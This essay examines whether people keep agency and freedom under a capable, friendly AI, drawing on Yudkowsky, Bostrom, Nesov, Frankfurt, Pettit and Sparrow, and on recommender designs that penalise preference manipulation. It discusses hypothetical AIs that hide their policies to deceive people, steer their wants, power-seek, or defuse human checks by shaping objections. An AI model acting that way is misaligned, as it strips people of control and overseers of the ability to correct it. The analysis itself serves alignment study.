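In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes living by one's own strength as steering one's future towards the outcomes one prefers. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers cannot do this very precisely, so they leave the person plenty to decide, but a much more capable AI might leave almost nothing.

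In the example, an AI forecasts that someone we can call Iris will earn $999,750 without its help. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest. On one view, Iris made 99.975% of the money. On the other, her effort made no difference to how rich she became, because if she had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen this and given her the whole million.

If Iris earns *e* dollars and the AI always forecasts correctly, its policy of topping up her earnings leaves her with

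$$\max(1{,}000{,}000,\ e).$$

Below a million, each extra dollar she earns means one dollar less from the AI. Her wealth therefore lacks counterfactual dependence on her work, meaning that a different choice about how hard to work would not have changed it. A second AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 whatever she does, which leaves her with

$$1{,}000{,}000 + e.$$

| Iris earns | Top-up she receives | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat grant |
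|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If Iris earns $999,750, the flat grant is 4,000 times as large as the top-up, and with the grant she has earned only about half of her total. But every dollar she earned added a dollar to that total. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helps her more and constrains her life less. The share of the money that Iris earned is thus a poor measure of her control. A better measure is how much the result would change if she acted differently, which can be a matter of degree. If an AI made up half of any shortfall, she would end up with 500,000 + *e*/2, so each dollar she earned below a million would add 50 cents.

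The two views differ on what would have happened if Iris had been idle. On the first, the gift would have been the same, so she would have had only $250. On the second, her idleness would have changed the forecast and so the gift. Yudkowsky relates this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand. He would take only the closed box, and he reasons about the AI's gift in the same way. But we can object to the top-up without solving Newcomb's problem. If the AI made no forecast and instead paid Iris the shortfall at the end of the year, she would end up with the same totals, and on both views her work would not have affected her wealth.

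One commenter objects that Iris's future still depends on her, since she can become rich through work or rich in idleness. This is true, and it limits the harm an AI can do if it cares only about her bank balance. If she earned her money by running a bakery, for example, the bakery exists because of her. The harm grows as the AI's preferences cover more of her life. In *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a 2022 LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagines an AI with preferences about everything. It would arrange for someone to sip water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if the earlier sip were better by a tiny fraction of a percent. An AI at the other extreme would have no preferences about the world beyond one narrow task.

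### The same gift for a different reason

Suppose the second AI gave Iris $1,000,000 because it had forecast her earnings and wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. Her gift, work and total would be the same as with the flat grant. Yudkowsky accepts that this AI would constrain her more, since it would have given her more if she had been going to earn less. The value of the help then seems to depend on how the AI reasoned, which can't be seen from the gift or the result. He admits that this is a little scary, because even a well-meaning AI could take all the right actions and still fail Iris because it chose them in the wrong way.

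He defends the preference by pointing out that people care how they reach some goals but not others. Someone who wants a cure for cancer may not mind who finds it, but someone who wants to make her own fortune would mind if an AI made it for her. An AI that respects what she wants has to respect her wish to make it herself.

A commenter suggests, more simply, that what matters is how the AI would have acted if Iris had worked more or less, not its reasoning as such. This makes the preference much less strange. A salesman on commission and one on a fixed salary may earn the same amount in March, but their contracts are still different. Iris can likewise care which policy the AI follows without caring about every detail of its thinking.

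An AI could hide its policy so that Iris kept working and felt in charge. The 2022 discussion includes a similar proposal for a superintelligence to determine outcomes while preserving people's experience of free choice. Yudkowsky rejects this kind of deception because people can want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

### Better rules in place of a helper

Yudkowsky bases his remedy on the law. Courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of what they do and plan accordingly. A superintelligence could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for them to use, and otherwise leave them alone. Gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people learn how it works and use it for their own purposes instead of praying for it to ignore their aeroplanes. Yudkowsky presents this remedy as a minimum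 standard that any other way of helping should meet, not necessarily as the best way to help.

The flat grant is a small example of such a rule. Commenters compare it to an unconditional income, and one of them prefers fixed rules about unemployment benefit to an official who decides how much money would be good for each claimant. But a fixed rule can also remove people's control. A benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned is stable and easy to understand, but it works like the top-up. So the rules also have to let people's choices make a difference.

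One commenter doubts that good rules could be simple. A rule against unwanted suffering, for example, would take a lot of judgement to apply, and people might end up living under an alien mind they could not understand. Yudkowsky replies that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. He thinks modern legal systems fail this test, since no one can know all the regulations.

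Stable rules can also be cruel, because an AI that refuses to make exceptions will not rescue Iris if she misunderstands a rule and loses everything. Another commenter suggests that the AI handle the worst dangers, such as accidental death, illness and asteroids, and leave the rest to people. This seems a sensible compromise, because few people want their survival to depend on their own efforts, even if they want their career to.

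The remedy does not fully solve the problem of foresight. An AI that could forecast everyone's life under each possible set of rules would be choosing between those lives when it chose the rules, much as Diana chose Manny's theft by assembling his zygote. Iris's choices would still make a difference under the rules, but the AI would have known them in advance. Someone in the 2022 discussion suggests that an AI might deliberately limit its ability to predict people. An AI might also keep the power to change the rules, and some philosophers think that such power makes people less free even if nobody uses it.

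### Minor characters

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky criticises the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the major ships and population centres. The human citizens stay healthy for about four hundred years, and a Mind will help them get almost anything they want. The Minds sometimes manipulate people, but Yudkowsky mainly objects that they have replaced the humans as the main characters.

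Yudkowsky finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children supposedly save Narnia from the White Witch, but Aslan, a godlike lion, defeats her and does not obviously need their help. Yudkowsky thinks people need to make their own destiny, and that giving them "cute little roles" which any Mind could perform better would not let them do so. He would prefer that people gradually become more intelligent and then decide what other minds to create.

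A citizen of the Culture could have as much control over her own life as Iris has with the flat grant and still be a minor character. This makes the complaint less serious for most people, who are not main characters in history now and don't expect to be. Yudkowsky is not troubled that far greater minds probably exist elsewhere. He objects to having them in the same world as people, where they would do things people would otherwise have done.

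Some of his readers defend the Minds. One argues that people need them as protection against human conquerors, who have destroyed many societies. Another points out that if people can grow into Minds, the first person to do so could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Limiting how fast people may improve would prevent this, but the commenter finds it odd to hold one person back because others are not ready. If the commenter is right, keeping machines out of the main role would not be enough to keep that role open to everyone.

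### Purpose when nobody needs the effort

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, and deep redundancy, in which even the things people do for themselves become unnecessary. For example, tiny machines could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could give them new skills without study. The Independent quotes a passage suggesting that parents might slightly harm their child by doing some of the parenting themselves.

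In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. People may lose purpose without such needs, because they could reach most goals more easily by asking an AI. One solution is artificial purpose, which people already create when they play golf. A golfer's aim is to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that drops the ball in doesn't achieve it.

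Other people can provide a more natural kind of purpose. If Ana cares about her sister's wishes, and her sister wants a wedding speech that Ana wrote herself, Ana has something to do that no AI can do for her. Bostrom thinks many traditions work this way, since robots performing the rituals would not count as continuing them. In terms of Iris's example, an AI can't top up these outcomes, because however good a speech it writes, the sister still lacks the one she wanted.

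This partly answers Yudkowsky, because Ana's speech is not a minor role that a Mind could perform better. But Bostrom also suggests that people could adopt wishes to give their friends something to do, which is closer to the invented roles that Yudkowsky dismisses. The solution also works only if people keep wanting things from one another. Bostrom expects some AI companions could become very compelling, and Ana's sister might one day prefer the AI's speech.

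Bostrom also asks whether a meaningful life requires achievement at all. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires people to produce something of value, which they could not do if all their effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals, or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against other goods such as pleasure. Even if Bostrom is right about meaning, appreciation does not restore control, because someone could love a world that would have been just as good whatever she did.

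### Being predicted and still deciding

In the LessWrong post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that superintelligence would not make human decisions unnecessary any more than the laws of physics do. Physics carries out what people do and, if determinism is true, also fixes it, but people still decide. In the same way, people do not lose agency merely because an AI knows what they will do or acts on their behalf.

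An earlier post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024), compares such an AI to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a machine. The machine may run text that looks very different from what the programmer wrote, but the meaning of the original still determines the result. Nesov also considers an AI that shows someone a formal proof of what they are about to do. They can ignore it and do something else, which would make the proof wrong. The proof controls them only if they are the sort of person who does whatever such proofs predict.

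Nesov is right that prediction alone does not take away Iris's control. If an AI wrote her future earnings in a sealed envelope and gave her nothing, her wealth would depend on her work just as before. But the comparison with physics fails when the AI adjusts its help to cancel the effects of her choices, because the laws of nature do not adjust to offset what people choose. With the top-up, Iris's decision to work is entirely her own but has no effect on her wealth. She can therefore keep the control over her decisions that Nesov mainly defends while losing control over their consequences, which is Yudkowsky's concern.

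A harder problem for Nesov is to say which decisions are a person's own when an AI can influence them. The result of a computer program depends only on its code and its input, and a machine that alters the result is no longer running that program. People are less well defined, because different events could lead the same person to very different decisions. Nesov therefore considers all the histories a person might live through. Some don't count, such as those in which an AI rewrites the person's brain. Acceptable histories include those with no superintelligence or expert swindlers, and those in which the person slowly becomes better at thinking with harmless tools. Together, the acceptable histories define the person's legitimate decisions.

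To find out whether Ana legitimately wants to move, we would imagine many versions of the last two years. In some she has no assistant, in others a colleague tells her about the rents, and in others she takes a course on making difficult decisions. The decision is hers if she makes it in nearly all of these versions, whatever the real assistant did, but not if she makes it only when an assistant gives her selective advice. This test is better than asking what she would have wanted without the AI, because it allows for ways she might have learned and changed her mind.

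It also gives Nesov a reason to think superintelligence can't replace people. An AI that pushed the imagined Ana towards an answer would spoil the history, so the AI has to let her reach her own. She can ask for help within a history, but the AI can't work out what she would decide without in some way consulting her.

The method still needs a rule for choosing the histories. Nesov would leave this mostly to the person's own decisions within them, so the acceptable histories are roughly those that the people in them would accept. But more than one set might pass this test. In the upbringing case, an Ana raised by the tutor would probably accept histories that include the tutor, and an Ana from another school might not. The starting point also matters. If the histories begin when she is thirty, they all include the tutor's work, and if they begin at her birth, there is hardly any Ana yet whose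 decisions we could compare.

Several commenters on the 2024 post object that an AI could control people's decisions by controlling their circumstances. Someone who puts a kettle on a lit stove controls whether the water boils, even without controlling each process inside it. An AI that wanted to help a woman find a husband might have a driverless car bump into hers when both passengers were in the mood to meet someone. The commenter who proposes this sees it as a fancier version of seating two friends together at a dinner party. But another commenter argues that if such arrangements never failed, people's decisions would in practice serve the AI's goals.

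Nesov replies that if an AI manipulates someone strongly enough, that person is no longer present, so the decisions are not theirs. This keeps the claim that people's decisions remain their own true, but partly by defining the manipulated person as someone else. A commenter asks whether someone who obeys a cult leader has also disappeared, and whether they come back when they stop obeying. The manipulated Ana has the same memories, friends and job as before, so it seems more accurate to say she has lost some control than to say she is gone.

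Nesov's account also allows people to have agency without ever existing physically. A superintelligence might work out their legitimate decisions by imagining them, and then carry those decisions out. Nesov accepts this, and adds that some of the imagined people might decide that they should exist in another form. In such a world, Ana's future would depend on what she is like but not on anything she physically did. The account also doesn't promise people much power. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects that, on the present course, humanity will probably survive with a tolerable quality of life but permanently lose its influence.

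### People who stop choosing

A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post suspects it misses the main danger, which is that people will defer to the AI instead of developing and keeping their own skills. Controlling short-term urges may be one of these skills, so a person who always deferred could lose some free will as well as self-determination. Nesov answers that the post was about whether human decisions become unnecessary. Imagined histories in which Ana kept practising may show what she would decide, but they don't give the real Ana any practice.

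Yudkowsky treats this as a separate danger of help because it depends on what people believe. They may stop using their strength if they think help is reliable. He observes that some children who grow up with huge trust funds never become strong, although others do. If Iris knew about the top-up, she would have no financial reason to work unless she could earn more than a million. With the flat grant, working would still add to her income, but she would need the money less and might stop anyway.

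People do seem to lose some skills this way, as the doctors did when they used AI to detect tumours. Choosing a job or a husband may be a different sort of skill, and people who leave those choices to an AI may not lose it as quickly. If Ana did lose it, she would find it harder to tell whether the AI was still choosing what she would have chosen.

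## Whether people are free under an AI that could interfere but does not

Suppose Ana replaces her assistant with one that only gives open advice. It could talk her into almost anything, and nothing would stop it, but it is not inclined to. She decides to stay in nursing for her own reasons. Some philosophers would say the assistant's unused power does not affect her freedom. Others think she is unfree simply because it has that power.

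### Black and Jones

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. Philosophers had until then taken the opposite almost for granted. In the paper's first example, a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even if the threat alone would have been enough to make him do it.

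Frankfurt changes the case because a critic could object that Jones might still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. In the new version, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and intervenes only if Jones is going to decide otherwise. He would then use hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain to get the decision he wants. Black can tell beforehand what Jones will decide because, for example, Jones's face always twitches before he makes one choice and never before the other. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

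Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt's explanation is that Black's readiness to intervene played no part in bringing about the act, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. By the interventionist test, Black was not a cause of the act.

Frankfurt notes that a programmed machine could take Black's place. An assistant that would have steered Ana only if she had been about to leave would be such a machine. Ana would have stayed even if she had been inclined to leave, so her staying would not have depended on her inclinations, much as Iris's wealth did not depend on her work. But since the assistant did not intervene, she would still have stayed for her own reasons, and her patients could fairly thank her for it.

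Philosophers still argue about the case. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply that Jones had an alternative, because Black needs some sign to act on and Jones could have given a different one. Defenders of this reply can agree that Jones is responsible, but it is hard to see how the ability to give a different sign, such as a twitch, could make him responsible. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but rejects Frankfurt's defense of it, arguing that his stories should not persuade anyone who starts from the common-sense principle.

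### Pettit on domination

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A slave whose master permitted everything was still a slave. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a theory of freedom that builds on this idea and that philosophers call republican. On his account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

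1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would be in certain choices that the other could make.

Interfering with a choice means removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty) or misrepresenting it, which includes manipulating the chooser's understanding. Interference is arbitrary if it is unchecked, even when it is kind and sensible. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and deciding where to live. Protection of these choices is sufficient, even if not absolute, when people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit calls this the eyeball test.

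One of Pettit's examples is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker can speak, but only with the employer's permission. Prospect's *Just freedom* describes another example, Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald denies her nothing but has great power over her, so Pettit does not consider her free.

Black dominates Jones in Pettit's sense, at least if the choice is an important one. Frankfurt and Pettit can still both be right. Jones's responsibility depends on why he acted, and Black had nothing to do with that. His freedom in Pettit's sense depends instead on his position, and he could do as he wished only because it suited Black. If Black went away, Jones would have the same reasons for acting but would no longer need anyone's permission. He lacks something closer to self-determination than to free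 will. People living under a friendly AI could similarly deserve as much praise and blame as they do now and yet be unfree.

### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we're lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a bad outcome even if the machines were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, examines his argument, which runs roughly like this:

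1. Benevolence is not enough, because people are unfree if anything has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power is compatible with liberty only if the people under it can contest it and, if it fails to convince them, check it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any check that people tried to put on it.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree.

A dictator who interferes only for people's own good is still a dictator. Pettit similarly holds that paternalism puts my will in place of yours, because I act on my idea of your interests and discount your own idea of them.

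The second step explains how people can be free under a government, even though it interferes with them all the time. The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and it must be "hostage to reason", which means that citizens can stop it if they are not convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it, but this AI would listen to reason only because it chose to.

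For the third step, Sparrow relies on writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expect a superintelligence to outwit attempts to limit its power. That is a large part of why they want it to be friendly, since its motives would matter much less if people could stop it. So people who hope for a friendly superintelligence have usually accepted this step already. Sparrow thinks the argument gives us reason to stop the research that might lead to such a machine.

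*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that legislators can leave a central bank independent partly because they can monitor it and change its mandate, as they occasionally do. When an institution dominates people, republicans usually propose to reform it, but if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no institution to reform. A formal right to override an AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice. The paper adds that Pettit's idea of contesting power was not designed for an agent so much more capable than the people contesting it, so applying the idea to AI may require new theory. This is a reason for some caution about Sparrow's second step.

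### An AI that could not want to interfere

Engineers might try to build an AI that would never want to control anyone. Sparrow replies that the AI could still interfere if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will. To preserve their freedom, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because it could not even want to. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If they did, its fixed idea of their interests might differ from their own. He also suggests that a machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, or as truly intelligent.

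Luck replies that an AI with unchangeable motives could still be an agent. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Pettit's definition of an agent supports Luck, because it requires only that a system can reliably bring about a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI could do that even if its motives could not change.

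Sparrow's other two doubts are more serious, because they concern who controls the AI's motives. If a company can retrain the AI, the company has power over everyone the AI can influence, even if the AI itself is harmless. If nobody can retrain it, nobody has that power, but people can't correct a mistake in the motives they gave it.

Luck's main reply is to reject the premise that people should want to be completely free. If Sparrow's argument works, it also applies to God, whom no one could overthrow, so anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. Luck would rather give up the premise. Suppose that new technology corrupts humanity, which then decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen. Luck thinks the future would be better if the AI could act against those interests, because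 it would then step in. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have while still leaving a good agent able to interfere for the right reasons. Luck compares this to parenting. Children cannot fully check their parents' power, and removing that power would deprive them of care and intimacy that they need.

This is an argument that the benefits of domination may outweigh its harms, and Luck accepts that the AI in the example does dominate people. But Krook holds that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy. The comparison with parents is inconclusive because parents' power over their children ends when the children grow up. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to trust with such power.

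### Institutions and rival systems

Pettit thinks a citizen can be free under a state without being able to defeat it. Citizens can control the state together if its powers are divided among bodies that check one another, if the law treats like cases alike, and if people can vote officials out and challenge their decisions in the courts, the media or the streets. When a decision goes against some citizens, they should have reason to think that this was bad luck, and not necessarily that someone in power was hostile to them.

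Several AI systems might check one another in a similar way. Adam Bales suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that systems that care about people could develop institutions that limit what any member can do to humans. If no system were far ahead of the rest, people might also ally with some systems against others.

One worry is that the systems could all join forces. Pettit faces the same worry about citizens, who might use their combined power against one of them. He answers that a group dominates someone only if it already has the power to act together; it is not enough that its members might acquire that power. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but they have no plan by which they could all attack cyclists. But hostile customers in a café do dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up. By this standard, AI systems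 that knew they could rely on each other's support would jointly dominate people even if they never used it, while rival systems that could not count on one another would not.

So Sparrow's third step is less secure than it looks, because a second superintelligence might be able to check the first for people who cannot do so themselves. But to be free, they would also need some control over the second system. Nora would not become free if Torvald needed his brother's agreement before overruling her and she had no say over either man.

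### Views on which unused power does not matter

Moen describes a "pure negative" view of freedom, associated with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. It holds that people are free to do something as long as no one prevents them, even if someone could. If this is right, a superintelligence that never interfered would leave everyone as free as before. The view also counts every act of prevention as a loss of freedom, whereas Pettit makes an exception for prevention that the affected person controls.

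Republicans reply with cases like the one in *Digital Domination* (2025), where a slave has a kind master who never interferes but could at any moment. It seems wrong to call the slave free. A defender of the negative view can say that the slave is badly off because the master might change his mind. Pettit agrees that this risk matters, but he thinks the slave can also complain about being in someone's power at all, however small the risk becomes.

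Human examples are a poor test of this second complaint, about power, because no real master or husband is certain to stay kind. Much of our reaction to Nora may come from thinking about what Torvald could do next year. If an AI were certain never to interfere, only the complaint about power would remain, and some people might no longer mind.

Niko Kolodny, whose theory Pettit discusses, thinks the real evil is subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. A more powerful person subordinates a weaker one only if the stronger uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker submits to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. Pettit objects that Torvald's complete goodwill would then be enough to solve Nora's problem. On Kolodny's theory, only individual human beings can subordinate anyone, so an AI could not, though presumably the people who ran it could.

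### Whether AI's gain must be people's loss

An AI's power can grow without anyone losing power. Bales distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through the money she earns, and the patients gain it through better health. Even power-over does not have to disempower people. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination", which always comes at someone else's expense.

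He adds two other ways people could lose power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the shape of civilisation. One can happen without the other. If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left people most of the Earth's resources, people could live well but would have almost no say in civilisation as a whole.

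The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, the ability to achieve one's goals, and doesn't directly imply that people would lose anything. But an AI might take resources that people need, or seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering with its plans. Bales points out that an AI may have reason to seek power over people only within a limited range of abilities, because a weak system could not control them and a very strong one might not benefit from their work or have reason to fear their anger. Even within that range, trade might serve it better than force.

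Bales accepts that people would plausibly be dominated in Pettit's sense if AI systems were capable and numerous enough and controlled crucial military and economic systems, even if they never acted against anyone. An AI that can do nearly everything can also interfere with nearly everyone. His distinctions therefore do not refute Sparrow's argument, but they limit what it establishes. People under a friendly superintelligence might be dominated and still live well and make the large decisions about their future.

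### When the power is over wants

Pettit's account already covers some preference steering. Selective advice misrepresents Ana's options, and choosing where to live is one of the basic liberties. If a company knows that it could train her assistant to give such advice, and nothing would stop it, the company dominates her to some extent even while the assistant advises her openly. Her ability to switch to another company's assistant reduces this power if that company is better controlled.

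The account fits the other kinds of steering less well. A tutor can give a child a love of new places without removing, replacing or misrepresenting any option, so Pettit's list of ways to interfere would have to be extended to cover changes to the standards by which people choose. He also holds that an agent must know about its power to dominate. If a music app can change its listeners' tastes and neither the app nor the company knows this, then on his view nobody dominates the listeners, even though their tastes are just as exposed to change.

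Still, Pettit's approach has an advantage here over its rivals. On the pure negative view, even an AI that used its power to change what Ana wanted would leave her free, because it would not prevent her from doing anything. On Kolodny's theory, as Pettit presents it, subordination depends partly on how people feel about power, so an AI's owners could reduce subordination by making everyone comfortable with their position. Pettit allows that people can be dominated without knowing or minding.

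It is also much harder to tell whether a power over someone's wants has been used. Ana would notice if someone locked her door, but if her assistant skilfully changed her wants, she might feel exactly as she would have if it had left her alone. Similarly, if Black can change Jones's desires, Jones may give the same sincere account of what he did whether he made up his own mind or Black altered him. Frankfurt would hold Jones responsible if he made up his own mind, but neither Jones nor anyone who blames him could easily find out whether he did.

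By steering what people want, an AI can also disable the check that Sparrow's second step requires. People contest power when they object to how it is used, and an AI that shaped their wants could remove their objections before they voiced them. Citizens might then keep all their legal rights to overrule the AI but never want to use them. To check such an AI, people would need evidence that does not depend on their feelings about it, such as records of what it said to them.

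## Designs and rules meant to leave people in charge of their wants

People can't object to steering they don't notice, so researchers have tried to build protection into AI systems by changing what earns a reward in training. Lawmakers and AI companies have also written rules about how AI may influence people. Some designs have exact formulas, so it's fairly easy to see what each one protects and what it leaves out.

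### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking how a recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. A company first trains a model on its records of what it showed people and what they picked. It then uses the model to predict how those people's preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compares the forecast with what it considers safe. The paper suggests two possible safe outcomes. Preferences could stay as they are, or they could develop as they would if the user saw randomly chosen items, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender.

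The company can also train the recommender to stay close to the safe courses. If $r(u)$ is the value of the chosen item according to preferences $u$, the system maximises the expected total of

$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{random}}).$$

The first term uses the preferences the user has at the time, the second her initial preferences, and the third the preferences she would have developed if she had been shown random items. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. A recommender can still raise the first term by making her easier to please, but doing so will usually lower the other two.

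In the 30-day example with items A and B, suppose that without the app the woman's preferences would have stayed the same. Both extra terms then use her initial preferences, by which A is worth 18 units and B 9. B's advantage on the first term is 3 units, so the app will choose A if the weights on the two extra terms add up to more than a third.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users who became more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users toward those preferences. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning did this when there was no penalty. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe courses.

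| Preferences used to score the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The method lowers engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but many companies would probably not accept voluntarily. It also requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences, which nobody can observe directly in real users.

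The company could not tell which changes are bad even from a perfect forecast. The penalty is the same for a new love of chamber music and a new love of gambling if both are equally far from the safe courses. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because some people want the change that a recommender would cause.

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms suggested a similar stopgap for AI in general. It penalises an AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objects that the problem is worse than Harms suggests, since plain facts can also change what people want, though he later added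 that this might be an overstatement. For instance, if open advice about rents puts Ana off moving, the AI would be penalised for giving it.

Byrnes considers a better baseline, which is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. An AI would then be manipulating Ana if it pushed her away from that conclusion and advising her if it pushed her towards it. But it isn't clear that endless reflection would lead to a single conclusion, or that she would stay sane. Byrnes also has no idea how to train an AI to have such an abstract motive. He rejects general limits on an AI's impact because good advice can change someone's life as much as manipulation can.

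### Removing the motive

A different approach lets preferences change but stops the AI from gaining by changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if its proper state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. This removes its incentive to push but doesn't give it any concern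 for the person, so if the person happens to fall in, the agent takes the short path.

In symbols, an ordinary agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, where $U$ is its total reward and $Z_a$ is how the delicate part develops after that action. The new objective is

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action $\bar a$. The designers have to choose the default. They can use the behaviour of a system they trust, a rule for how preferences normally develop, or simply the preferences the person has now.

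If Ana's assistant earned a fee when she moved, this objective would score each message as if her wants had developed along the default course. The assistant could not raise its score by repeatedly mentioning the pay to make her want to go. The objective also would not penalise open advice for changing her wants.

However, the method removes only the motive to change people's preferences, so a system can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation where people grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing people the same topics. The design is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that influence without a motive rarely harms them, and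 this is hard to prove. Designers also usually can't measure $Z_{\bar a}$ by experiment, because they never see what would have happened to the same person after the default action. They have to simulate the person instead, and the simulation may be wrong.

Byrnes raises a different objection to any AI that has no preference about what people end up wanting. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and plans how to correct the confusion. This means trying to change the listener's mind, and beliefs and desires affect each other.

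The objection is strong against an AI that is indifferent to everything in the listener's head, but path-specific objectives are more selective. The designers could reward a tutor for a pupil's understanding of a theory and treat only the pupil's wants as delicate. The tutor would then gain from explaining the theory well but not from making the pupil want to join a political party. The designers would still need a test that the tutor could pass only by improving the pupil's understanding. The division also fails for some questions. For example, someone who learns what animals go through on farms may be unable to separate understanding this from wanting it to stop.

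Designers could also try to remove an AI's ability to manipulate people rather than its motive. Byrnes imagines an AI like a brilliant engineer with no social skills, but he expects that a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually work out how people function.

### Counting what a person can bring about

The designs so far depend on an account of a person's preferences, but that account may be wrong, or the preferences may already have been steered. Empowerment avoids this problem because it measures how much a person's actions can affect the future, whatever the person wants. *AvE* (2020) proposed that an assistant could learn to help people by increasing this influence, without guessing their goals.

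In the simplest case, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can choose among four outcomes has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. If all their actions lead to the same outcome, they have $\log_2 1 = 0$. When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment is the greatest amount of information that the person's actions could carry into future states.

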